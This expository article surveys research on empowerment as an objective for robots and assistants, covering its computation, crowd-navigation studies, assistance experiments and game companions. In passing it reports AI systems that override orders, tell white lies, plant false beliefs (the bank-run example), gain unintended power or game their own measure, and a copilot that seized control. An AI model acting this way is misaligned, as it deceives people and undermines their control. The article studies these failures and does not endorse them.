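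Because the robot's obedience is only learned, it may ignore an explicit order if it predicts that the person will be better off for it, even if the person doesn't realise this. It may also tell white lies. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest limiting what such robots can do until they understand people well enough. Heitzig and Potham's robot has less reason to overrule anyone, because it doesn't judge which of a person's goals are good for them. Giving orders is also one of the ways people reach those goals.

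Another problem is that the robot judges harm through the person's own model, so it looks only as far ahead as it thinks the person does. It might fail to protect them from a danger they couldn't foresee but would certainly mind. Da Costa and colleagues have not built such a robot, and they say that researchers are a long way from applying the idea beyond toy examples.

### Models of people

Both proposals require the robot to know far more about people than Salge and Polani's does. Da Costa and colleagues' robot has to infer a person's whole model of the world from what the person does. They note that this is much easier if the robot assumes that the person's model is like its own, but that assumption is doubtful for a machine whose body and senses are so unlike a person's.

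Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a set of possible goals and a prediction of how people would pursue each one, including their habits, mistakes, beliefs and norms. They think language models could supply much of this. The robot would then depend on language again, which Salge and Polani had set out to avoid. But it would need only general facts about people, not records of what a particular person wants. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. The more it learned, the more it would resemble the assistants in assistance games.

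A robot that learns its own model of people may overestimate how well they choose. It will then calculate a high goal-based power for them even though nothing has improved for them. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and ask for independent researchers to look for such failures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could manipulate which goals it counts. They don't claim that goal-based power or channel capacity is a safe objective on its own.

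Even with an accurate model, the robot could act in ways that people would object to. Heitzig and Potham warn that it might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would leave them worse off. In a bank run, for example, it might tell each customer that the others were leaving their money in, because everyone could reach more of their goals if they all believed it. One remedy would be to lower the robot's score when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions.

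The robot might also gain power without aiming to. If it did research for someone and reported everything it found, it might still be able to understand and use results that the person could not. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this or the deception should count as a fault, because the robot would do either only if it increased people's power by their measure. That is a weak defence, since they also expect the measure to miss important aspects of power. For that reason, they want the robot to choose high-scoring actions more often than low-scoring ones, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring action.

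## Computing empowerment and sharing space with people

A robot can use any of these measures only if it can compute the measure before it has to act. Channel capacity becomes harder to compute as the horizon gets longer. A robot on the grid has five actions, so it has 125 possible sequences of three actions and 9,765,625 sequences of ten. Each further step multiplies the number of sequences by five, so a computer five times as fast lets the robot look only one step further ahead.

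When actions work perfectly, the robot doesn't have to check every sequence. Ten steps across open floor can lead to only 221 different cells, so nearly all the sequences are duplicates. The robot can list the cells within one step, extend the list a step at a time, and take the logarithm of the final count, which gives 7.79 bits. Noise generally rules out this method because each sequence can lead to several cells with different probabilities. The robot then needs a table with a row for every sequence and a column for every cell, which at ten steps has more than two billion entries. It also has to find the mixture of sequences that transmits the most information, and repeat the calculation for every state it compares.

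### Exact values for small problems

The standard way to find that mixture is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. Salge and colleagues set it out for empowerment. The algorithm starts by giving every action, or every sequence of actions, the same probability. It then scores each action by how much its results stand out from the results of the whole mixture:

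$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

Here $p(s')$ is the overall probability of the reading $s'$ under the current mixture. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and scores the actions again. The average score is the current estimate of empowerment, and the algorithm stops when the estimate barely changes.

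In the corner of the grid, one round is enough. With equal probabilities, each of the three actions that leave the robot in place scores 0.74 bits and each of the two that move it scores 2.32, for an average of 1.37. The update lowers the probability of each action that leaves the robot in place from 1/5 to 1/9 and raises that of each of the other two to 1/3. Every action then scores 1.58 bits, so another round would not change the probabilities.

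The algorithm needs more computation when actions are noisy. For example, a robot might only be able to stay put or drive forward, with a sticky wheel that makes "forward" fail half the time. Choosing the two actions with equal probability gives 0.311 bits. Over many rounds, the algorithm shifts probability towards staying put, the reliable action, until "forward" has a probability of 40%, which gives 0.322 bits.

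These calculations are easy for two or five actions, but not for ten million sequences. In *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt judged that the algorithm requires too much computation for a robot to run while operating. Heitzig and Potham object to what channel capacity measures, and also mention that it is difficult to compute.

### Sampling and approximation

The simplest remedy is to try a random sample of sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani used a method of this kind for simulated block-building agents in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). On open floor, a thousand random ten-step sequences would find only about half of the 221 cells, because the outlying cells are hard to reach by chance. Only one sequence in almost ten million goes north at every step. The empowerment estimate would therefore be about one bit too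 low. An error that is the same everywhere does little harm, since the robot only compares states, but the sample could also miss the only route to an exit.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed "impoverished empowerment", which chooses the sequences more carefully. It keeps a limited number of short sequences that lead to different places, then builds longer sequences from their endpoints. A little noise helps because it favours endpoints that are far apart, which represent more varied options.

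Real robots move continuously rather than from cell to cell, which creates another problem. If a robot could set and sense its position with perfect precision, its empowerment would be infinite, because a single number can carry any amount of information in its decimal places. Dividing the floor into cells avoids this but can create false differences in empowerment between places. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time while the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have more options at 1.5, where a small step can change the rounded number, than at 1.0, where it can't, although the floor is the same in both places.

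Jung, Polani and Stone, in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), adapted the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to continuous positions. The sampling version of their method uses the robot's model to generate many possible results of each action, then calculates how likely the other actions were to produce the same results. The more the results overlap, the less it matters which of those actions the robot chooses. The method handles many kinds of motion, but Salge and colleagues report that all the demonstrations had to run offline.

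A much faster approximation treats the robot's surroundings like a telephone line, in which the output is the input multiplied by a constant, plus bell-shaped random noise. For a single direction of movement, the capacity is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g^2 P}{N}\right),$$

where $g$ is how strongly the action affects the reading, $P$ limits the average squared size of the action, and $N$ is the variance of the noise. If the effect of an action is typically three times as large as the noise, empowerment is 1.66 bits. If mud halves the effect, it falls to 0.85 bits. For several directions, a standard procedure divides the available power among them and adds up the capacities.

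The method assumes that small changes in action have proportionate effects. That is reasonable for a wheel on a flat floor but not for a box that suddenly comes within reach, which is the kind of new option empowerment is good at detecting. The designer also has to choose $P$, and the choice can change the robot's behaviour. In simulations of a pendulum, the controller swung the pendulum up and balanced it when the motor was weak. With a stronger motor, it sometimes left the pendulum hanging, since the motor could reach everything important from there.

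### The learned lower bound

The studies of robots in crowds used another approach, in which neural networks learn an estimate that cannot exceed the true value, provided that the model of the world is correct:

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s', r) - \log_2 \omega(a \mid r)\right].$$

One network, $\omega$, proposes actions. Another, $q$, takes the situation before and after an action as input and predicts which action was taken. If its predictions are accurate, the actions must have had distinguishable effects. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the average, which replaces the search over all mixtures of actions.

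On open floor with five equally likely actions, a perfect guesser gives the correct value, 2.32 bits. A guesser that always gives the right action 80% probability yields only 2.00 bits, and one that has learned nothing yields 0. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) includes a short derivation showing why the estimate never exceeds the true information. The shortfall is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the guesser's probabilities are from the correct ones, which is never negative.

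*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) compared exact empowerment values for small environments, with up to 400 states, to estimates that networks had learned from 20 × 20 images. The maps of exact and estimated values peaked in the same places, so an agent would have behaved the same way with either. The amount of computation the learned method needed also did not grow exponentially with the horizon.

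The guarantee can fail because the robot usually learns its model of the world too. If that model exaggerates how much control a person has, the estimate can exceed the person's real empowerment. The estimate may also be more accurate in some situations than in others, so a robot could prefer one situation to another only because its guesser was trained more there.

### Which senses count

To compute human empowerment, the robot needs a model of the person's actions and senses. A map of the room and the robot's own sensor readings aren't enough, because they don't show which differences matter to the person. Salge and Polani treat the choice of senses, like the horizon, as a hidden parameter of the method.

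Leaving out a sense can make the robot ignore a loss, as with the blocked view through a window, but including too many senses can be just as bad. If a person is shut in a closet one cell wide, all five of their actions leave them in the same place, so their empowerment measured by position is 0 bits. But people can also feel their own muscles move. If the designer adds that sense to the model, all five attempts feel different and the value rises to 2.32 bits, the same as on open floor. Because every sequence of attempts feels different, the two values match at any horizon, and the robot would have no reason to open the door.

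A designer who wants to protect freedom of movement should therefore leave the feeling of movement out of the model of the person, even though doing so makes the model less accurate. This is odd for a measure that is supposed to take the person's point of view.

Calculated empowerment also depends on the list of actions the model assumes a person can take. Suppose a building has steps and a ramp side by side, and the robot's model assumes that everyone can climb steps. The robot could park across the ramp and detect almost no loss, because the modelled person can still get in. A wheelchair user could no longer get in. The formula would show this loss with a model of that person, but the robot would need to know which model to use before it parked.

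The choice of senses also determines whether human empowerment differs from transfer empowerment. If the robot and the person could both sense everything, the two would be identical, because the person's actions would have the same effect on both sets of readings. In Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot and the person each sense only their own position, which keeps the two quantities distinct. This lets a designer weight them differently, which Salge and Polani want because they expect a bit of human empowerment to be more valuable than a bit of transfer empowerment.

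A robot may have to learn these models as it goes. Salge and Polani point out that empowerment falls when the robot is unsure what an action will do, whether because the world is unpredictable or because the robot hasn't learned enough. A person can therefore seem to have few options merely because the robot doesn't know what their actions would achieve. The robot might then prefer to keep people in rooms it understands, even if they would have more freedom elsewhere.

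### Robots among pedestrians

In 2013, Leu and colleagues described a robot that was programmed to follow a person and used empowerment to adjust how it did so. The robot had to learn how its surroundings responded to its movements. According to Salge and Polani, it scaled its empowerment map by distance from the person, so that moving towards higher values also brought it closer to the person. The model didn't include the person's behaviour, so the robot could keep out of tight corners but couldn't tell whether it was limiting anyone else.

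The reverse arrangement, a robot that looks after the movement of the people around it, came seven years later. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to cross a space shared with five simulated people. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. The reward was

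$$R = 0.75\,\hat{I} + 0.25\,R_e,$$

where $\hat{I}$ is the learned estimate of the people's empowerment and $R_e$ is a conventional navigation reward. The conventional part gave the robot 1 point for reaching its destination, took away a quarter of a point for a collision, and imposed a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of someone.

Each simulated person could choose a velocity and sensed a small map centred on themselves, which showed their neighbours' positions and velocities. The estimate covered only one time step, which avoids the rapid growth in the number of sequences over longer horizons. The learning method partly compensates for the short horizon by adding up rewards along the robot's whole path. But a sum of one-step values is not the same as empowerment over many steps, and the sum would still not reflect the walls around a person in the middle of the closed 3 × 3 room.

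After training for 10,000 episodes, the robot went through 500 test episodes. Its strongest rival was SARL, another learning robot whose reward also favours reaching the destination and penalises collisions. Both succeeded 99% of the time. Their collision rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, a difference of less than one episode in 500. The robots differed much more in their effect on people:

| Robot | Robot's travel time (s) | People's travel time (s) | Distance from people (m) | Jerk (m/s³) |
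|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with human empowerment | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Invisible to the people | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The robot trained with human empowerment took 0.3 seconds longer than SARL, but the people around it arrived 1.6 seconds sooner on average. They took 9.1 seconds, the same as with a robot they couldn't see and so never had to avoid. The invisible robot made a wide detour, while the empowerment robot's path was only 0.1 metres longer than SARL's. The empowerment robot also had the lowest jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. Van der Heiden and colleagues attribute this to the fact that erratic movement would reduce empowerment.

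One example shows how the empowerment robot saved people time. SARL drove straight for its destination and arrived after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five people had reached theirs. It had learned that people would get out of its way. In the same scene, the empowerment robot waited for three people to pass and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time everyone else had arrived too. It behaved considerately even though nobody had written a rule about giving way.

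The results are weaker evidence about safety. The reward penalised collisions separately, so they don't show whether a robot guided by human empowerment alone would avoid hitting people. ORCA, a conventional method that calculates velocities to keep everyone apart and doesn't use empowerment, had no collisions in the same tests. The simulated people also used ORCA, which made them more orderly and cooperative than a real crowd, where someone might stop to look at a phone or run after a child.

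Van der Heiden and colleagues also had 30 people each steer a simulated person across the robot's path and then rate the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot scored highest, and the differences among the three robots in the table were statistically significant. This is encouraging, but steering a figure on a screen is different from having a heavy machine come towards you.

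### Measuring a robot's effect on a crowd

Engineers could use human empowerment to compare robots that aren't designed to maximise it, by calculating how much freedom each robot leaves to the people around it. Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025) proposed this in a human-robot interaction conference paper, *In Search of a Lost Metric*. They simulated people and a robot starting around a circle and crossing to the opposite side, and ran 500 trials with each of four navigation methods.

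Estimated empowerment fell as the crowd converged on the centre and recovered as people moved apart. It was also lower in larger crowds. A standard measure of discomfort stayed at zero for most of an episode and jumped when the robot came very close to someone, so it did not reflect the gradual loss of room beforehand. Empowerment has an advantage here because a person may have to slow down or turn well before a robot enters their personal space.

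The comparison between robots is less convincing. Statistical tests separated two of the methods from all the others, and the overall p-value has 265 zeros after the decimal point. This shows that the scores differ, but not that people would notice the difference or prefer the robot with the higher score. Baddam and colleagues acknowledge that user studies still have to test this, and their trials involved no human participants.

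Collisions are also a problem for the score, because a collision ended the episode and only the empowerment before it was averaged. Baddam and colleagues note that methods with low success rates could therefore still have high empowerment. One of the four methods, which drove in a straight line, succeeded in only 5% of trials. If a robot can knock someone over and still score well, engineers need to report collisions separately or keep measuring empowerment afterwards, including the options the injured person has lost.

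The numbers may not strictly be channel capacity either. The formula takes the maximum over all ways of acting, but the training procedure fits the distribution of actions to what the simulated people actually did, so the measure includes habits it was supposed to exclude. The choice of senses is also awkward. As in the 2020 study, the people sensed a map of their neighbours. When nobody is nearby, that map stays empty whatever a person does, so their exact empowerment would be zero, although intuitively a walker has the most freedom in an empty square.

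Researchers who test navigation on physical robots have not agreed on what to measure. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots in real spaces, uses four measures of efficiency and six of social behaviour, and describes the choice of measures as an open research problem. They include how smoothly the robot steers and the "social work" it exerts on people, which is based on a model that treats pedestrians as if forces pushed them apart. Engineers can calculate such measures from a recording of where everyone went. Calculating human empowerment also requires a model of where people could have gone. If that model is good, empowerment is more informative than the other measures, but if the model is poor, the result is harder to check.

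### Helping without knowing the goal

Human empowerment should also lead a robot to help people, as when it blocked the laser. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, including Polani, tested this against the more usual approach, in which an assistant works out what someone wants and helps them get it.

In one example, a person is in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let them walk. Clearing a path helps wherever the person wants to go, and it leaves them in charge. In another example, a robot operates four doors, but one is too small for the person and two lead to the same place. Opening all four would give the person no more places to go than opening the right two, so human empowerment gives the robot a reason to open only two.

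In the main comparison, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and the robot could move the blocks but didn't know the person's destination. The robot estimated empowerment by trying 1,000 random sequences of actions and counting the different arrangements of person and blocks they produced. The alternative methods inferred the destination from the person's movements. One treated every cell as a possible destination, and another considered only two, which either included the right one or did not. Each figure below comes from 100 trials.

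| What the robot used | Success, person in a corner | Average steps | Success, person in the centre | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible goals, one correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Two possible goals, neither correct | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Every cell as a possible goal | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Human empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |

Empowerment was slower but never failed. Goal inference failed when the robot guessed wrong and pushed a block onto the person's destination. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no new information, so neither of them moved again. The step counts leave out these failures, which makes the inferring robots look faster than they were. When the two likely goals are already known, the robot should use that information, and Du and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. For instance,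 an inferring robot that gets stuck could switch to empowerment, which would favor moving the block.

Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game is difficult because the craft drifts and tips over easily. A software copilot could change the player's commands but had no information about where the flags were. Each participant played 50 rounds with an ordinary learning copilot and 50 with one that received a bonus for empowerment, without being told how the two differed. Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, which had learned to slow and steady the craft without being programmed to.

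Channel capacity would have taken too long to compute while people played, so the program based that bonus on how widely the final positions varied across ten random continuations from each state. Variance is a rough substitute for channel capacity. If a craft can reach ten places, numbered 1 to 10, the choice is worth 3.32 bits and the variance is 8.25, but if it can reach only −10 and 10, the choice is worth 1 bit and the variance is 100. Random gusts of wind would also increase the variance while reducing the pilot's control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes similar noise everywhere. The improvement is evidence that a measure inspired by empowerment can help people, but it doesn't test the formula itself.

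The bonus also rewarded states from which the craft could go to many places, whether or not it would follow the player's commands. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, and sometimes prevented any landing. Landing reduced the bonus because a landed craft can't go anywhere else. Transfer empowerment might have reduced the problem, because a copilot that ignores the player makes the player's commands less effective. But an assistant rewarded for having options will always tend to resist someone using them up, unless it is also rewarded for the task, as this copilot was for a successful landing.

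The later paper *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced channel capacity with effective empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actual behaviour carries about future states. An assistant can estimate this by learning which actions tend to precede which later situations, without searching over every way the person might behave. The method outperformed earlier ones in simulated tasks and worked in *Overcooked*, a game in which players share a kitchen.

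Effective empowerment solves one problem from the previous section. A person who has no use for the hall's seven switches won't flip them, so the switches add little to the total. But it also makes the measure depend on the person's habits again, so the assistant has less reason to keep a front door unlocked for someone who rarely uses it. Like Du's robot, the assistant also looks after one person, and what helps that person may get in the way of a bystander. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is about this problem.

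### What people notice

Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, who linked low empowerment to frustration, did use empowerment itself in their control-task experiments. But the participants were operating a system, not sharing a room with a robot that was trying to increase their options.

The *Lunar Lander* players come closer to that situation, and their answers were mixed. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the empowerment copilot 6.4 for making parts of the task easier, against 5.55 for the other copilot, a statistically significant difference. They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control, 4.7 against 3.6, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Several players said that the copilot made the craft steadier and took away some of their control over the side thrusters. Most could use the extra stability to land, so they gave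 up one kind of control and gained another that was useful. An assistant can't determine from a single total in bits whether a person would accept that exchange.

People may also react to a robot's own motives, regardless of how those motives affect human options. Scheunemann, Salge, Polani and Dautenhahn (2022), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 24 people interact with a small rolling Sphero toy robot modelled on BB-8 from *Star Wars*. In one condition the robot adapted its behaviour to satisfy a motive of its own, and in the other it reacted to people but did not adapt. Participants rated the self-motivated robot as warmer, a quality that covers friendliness and trustworthiness. Its motive was to maximise predictive information, which measures how much information a robot's past sensor readings give about its future ones. This leads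 a robot to seek experiences that are varied but still predictable. Predictive information is related to empowerment, but it doesn't measure what anyone could do, and the robot was not trying to protect the participants' options. The study suggests that people can warm to a machine with motives of its own, at least when the machine is small.

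## Danger and harm

Asimov's First Law forbids harm to humans, but the empowerment formula has no term for harm. Salge and Polani expect a robot that maintains human empowerment to protect people anyway, because death and injury take away options. The robot would not need a definition of harm or a list of dangers. Bullets, fires and open pits all lower the empowerment it calculates for a person, provided that its forward model includes what they do to people.

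Salge and Polani add that an agent's empowerment typically falls as it nears destruction, so the decline can serve as a warning. The laser simulation couldn't test whether a robot would save anyone, since the laser only blocked the person's way. The main test was a computer game from the year before.

### The companion in the dungeon

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a small dungeon game with a player, a computer-controlled companion and enemies, who take turns in that order. On each turn, a character can move one cell, shoot in the direction it is facing, or do nothing. Shots have a limited range and reduce the target's health. The enemies always chase or shoot at the player or the companion, whichever is closer. The player has to get past them to reach a goal.

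The companion follows a rule called coupled empowerment maximisation. For each action it could take, it predicts what the enemies and the player might do next, and chooses the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{companion}} + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{transfer}}.$$

Each term is an average over the predicted situations, computed with a horizon of two turns. Transfer empowerment is measured here from the companion's actions to the player's senses, though Salge and Polani later preferred the opposite direction. Guckelsberger and his co-authors found the weights by experiment and used the same ones in every scene. With these weights, one bit of the player's empowerment counts as much as 2.5 bits of the companion's own.

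In the first scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player. The companion kills the enemy, even when the enemy is no threat to the companion. The other two weights do not affect this result, but if the player's weight is zero, the companion has no reason to intervene.

At first the companion ignored injuries that would not immediately kill the player, and sometimes shot the player itself, because an injury did not reduce what the player could do. Guckelsberger and colleagues then changed the game so that a character's chance of acting successfully was proportional to its remaining health, and a character whose action failed did nothing that turn. The table applies this change to a person on the open grid who can have up to four health points, with a one-step horizon.

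| Health left | Empowerment, original rule (bits) | Empowerment, changed rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the changed rule, every injury reduces what the player can do, and the companion protects the player from harm as well as death. The rule is also more realistic, because injured people and animals can usually do less.

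But the table also shows that someone who is badly hurt has little empowerment left to lose. Saving a person with one health point preserves 0.5 bits, while saving a healthy person preserves 2.32. The problem is worse for the person in the chair who directs a robot with gestures. Their human empowerment, measured by position alone, is already zero, so their death would reduce only their transfer empowerment. The robot would register only the loss of someone who gave it commands. A model that included the person's sight and speech would capture more of the loss.

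### Following, trusting and rescuing

A companion can't protect a player it has lost. In another scene, the player walks through a narrow corridor into a second room. A companion that considered only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of the first room, because it would have fewer ways to move in the corridor. On the grid, a robot with a two-step horizon can reach 13 cells on open floor but only 5 in a corridor one cell wide, so it loses 1.38 bits of empowerment by entering. With the game's weights, it would enter if its transfer empowerment rose by more than 0.92 bits. In the game, the companion followed the player when transfer empowerment had a weight of at least 0.3.

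The companion also tended to flee from the player because it assumed the player was equally likely to take any of six possible actions, including shooting it. A companion with one health point left, standing in front of the player, would predict a one-in-six chance of dying. It therefore kept out of the player's line of fire.

Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a "trust" assumption. The companion ignores any action by the player that would probably reduce its own empowerment to zero, but still takes the enemies' attacks into account. They consider some such assumption strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, whereas a companion that looked far enough ahead could do without the change to health. Salge and Polani suggest that a real robot should make the same assumption, so that it deals with actual threats and doesn't treat everyone as a possible attacker. The assumption would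 be a mistake around people who might damage the robot by accident, such as a careless forklift driver.

In the last scene, one enemy threatens the companion while another threatens the player. If the player can survive a hit, the companion first moves out of danger and lets the player take the damage. It then kills the player's attacker before a second hit can kill the player. Finally, the companion and the remaining enemy follow each other around until the companion kills it. The companion takes the action with the highest score on each turn, without being programmed to follow this sequence.

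If the player has only one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player. The weights help explain why it does this when the player would die but not when the player would only be injured. Transfer empowerment disappears if either of them dies, so when one must die, the comparison is between half of the player's empowerment and a fifth of the companion's. When the player would only be injured, the companion's death would reduce the weighted total more than the injury would. The example doesn't show whether a real robot should ever put itself first.

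These scenes show that a short formula can produce a rescue, but not how often it would, because Guckelsberger and colleagues described the companion's behaviour without scoring it. They compared the full rule with versions that lacked one part, such as transfer empowerment or trust, but had no rival companion as a baseline.

### An enemy made from the same formula

If losing options is bad for a player, a character that tries to reduce those options should make a good enemy. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius tested this in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) by giving the player's empowerment a weight of −0.5. They gave the character's own empowerment a weight of 0.5 and transfer empowerment a weight of 0.1, and used a horizon of three steps.

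The resulting enemy adapted to the abilities the game gave it. When it could push, it shoved the player into lava and blocked every way back, and when it could set off distant traps, it chose the ones aimed at the player. With a lower weight on its own empowerment and a stronger negative weight on the player's, it became a "daredevil" that chased the player and took more risks.

When Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the agent the power to heal, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then healed the player just enough to prevent death, leaving them too weak to escape. Keeping the player alive raised the agent's own empowerment because it could control a living player. When the researchers lowered the weight on the agent's own empowerment, it let the player die. A robot that values its own influence can therefore have a reason to keep someone alive that is unrelated to the person's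 good.

This study was also qualitative. The helper and the enemy differ mainly in whether one weight is positive or negative. CORDIS's *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, a European Commission summary of Salge's game project, notes that antagonistic behaviour would be dangerous in a real robot.

### Counting the results

A master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, tested for supportive and antagonistic behaviour in 39,240 games on 120 maps with varying rules. A standard game-playing program acted as the player, alongside characters with three different settings of the weights. The player scored fewer points with the antagonistic character than with one that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge.

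The thesis is weaker evidence about people because its player was a program, but it counts against the hypothesis that coupled empowerment produces good companions in a wide range of games. Hindering may be easier than helping, since almost any obstacle can get in a player's way, while an extra option helps only if the player has a use for it.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) had better results with a related measure in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. In their game of tag, several pursuers chased a "leader". Three helpers, trained to increase the leader's choice, learned to get in the pursuers' way. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers moved at random or were trained directly on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer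 catches it, while its choice changes all the time and gives the helpers more to learn from.

The measure of choice was how unpredictable the leader's next action was. This averaged 56.7% of the maximum in games where the leader did well and 26.9% in games where the leader did badly. A leader with a pursuer close behind has only one sensible action, so its choice is low. But this works because the leader has already learned to run away. Someone who hadn't noticed the danger would keep behaving freely, and the helpers would see no loss of choice. Channel capacity doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on what the person could do, regardless of what they are doing.

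### Options and harm

In all these games, danger means losing health or getting caught, and both reduce a character's options. Harm outside games is a broader idea. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes prominent definitions of harm in similar terms. Richens and his co-authors turn the account into a formula:

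$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\right].$$

$U$ measures how well off the person is. The formula compares what happened with what would have happened under some default action, such as giving a patient no treatment.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so a robot that compared average human empowerment would rate them equally if the survivors recovered equally well. But the first treatment harms nobody, while 10% of all patients would be killed by the second and would have survived without it. Richens and colleagues think doctors are right to avoid the second treatment.

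A designer could combine the two approaches by using human empowerment as $U$. The robot would then distinguish taking options away from failing to add them, which the ordinary calculation treats alike. It would prefer the first treatment. It would still miss any harm that leaves a person's options unchanged or falls beyond its horizon.

### Harm that comes later

Suppose a robot is renovating a house and could sand a ceiling that contains asbestos. The dust may cause a fatal disease decades later, but it doesn't limit what the people in the house can do in the next few minutes. A robot with a horizon of minutes would sand the ceiling if that was the quickest way to finish the job.

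Medical treatment creates the opposite problem, because the loss comes first. Suppose a person on the grid needs an operation. With it, they are unconscious for three time steps and then recover fully. Without it, they can walk around for three time steps and then die. The table shows their empowerment at different horizons.

| Horizon (steps) | With the operation (bits) | Without it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
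| 2 | 0 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.70 | 0 |

A robot that looked two or three steps ahead would keep the person away from the surgeon, while one that looked four steps ahead would take them to the operating theatre. Safety laws raise a similar problem. A seat belt restricts a passenger on every journey but saves them on very few, so a robot that looked only a few seconds ahead on a quiet road would have a reason to unfasten it.

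Salge and Polani reply that the robot could use a longer horizon. This would deal with the operation and the seat belt if the robot could compute that far ahead and predict the patient's recovery and the chance of a crash. They suggest planning at several levels of detail, from single movements to longer stretches of time, but leave the methods to future work.

A longer horizon doesn't always help either. In another of Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests, the leader's goal lay at the end of a dead-end passage. With a short horizon and a high weight on the future, their helper blocked the entrance, because the leader would have less choice inside. With a longer horizon, it stopped doing this. But when they ran Du and colleagues' empowerment method on the same test, its helper left the passage open with a horizon of one step and blocked it with horizons of three and twelve. They suspect that the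 method's estimate mixed the helper's options with the leader's.

The change to health in the dungeon game suggests another remedy. A designer could make the forward model treat anyone who breathes asbestos dust as immediately slightly less capable, so that the robot would avoid the dust without looking decades ahead. This would probably work for known hazards, but somebody would have to list them, and the model would then contain a set of safety rules in numerical form.

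### Dangerous tools and chosen risks

A power saw gives a person more options, so a robot that considered only what the person could do with the saw would hand it over. It would give the saw to a child as readily as to a carpenter if its model gave both the same abilities. To recognize the danger, the robot also has to predict what the person is likely to do.

Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that uses their goal-based measure of power, and takes the future into account, to weigh the options a person gains now against those the person would lose by getting hurt. It would provide the means of self-harm only if it believed the person most probably wouldn't use them that way. This is an unproven hypothesis, but their formula shows how cautious such a robot might be.

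Suppose a tool doubles the number of goals a person can reliably reach, from 1,000 to 2,000. This raises their power from 9.97 bits to 10.97. But the tool might also soon kill them, which would leave them with 0 bits. A robot that averaged the bits would hand over the tool if the chance of death was below about 9%. Heitzig and Potham's robot gives more weight to bad outcomes when it averages. With the relevant parameters set to 1, it would hand over the tool only if the chance of death was below about 0.05%.

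That is a large improvement, and it mostly answers the objection about dangerous tools. Salge and Polani's robot could use the same kind of averaging. The designer would still have to choose the parameters, and the robot would have to predict accidents accurately, which is hard because they are so rare.

People who choose a risk are harder to deal with. Suppose a person on the grid stands next to a fatal drop that the robot can block off. Blocking it lowers the person's one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2.00. A robot that maximized expected empowerment would therefore block the edge if it put the chance of the person going over at more than 14%. The calculation is the same for a hiker who might slip and a climber who has decided to go down. The robot should step in if the hiker has even a 10% chance of slipping, but a climber who understands the danger may reasonably object to any interference.

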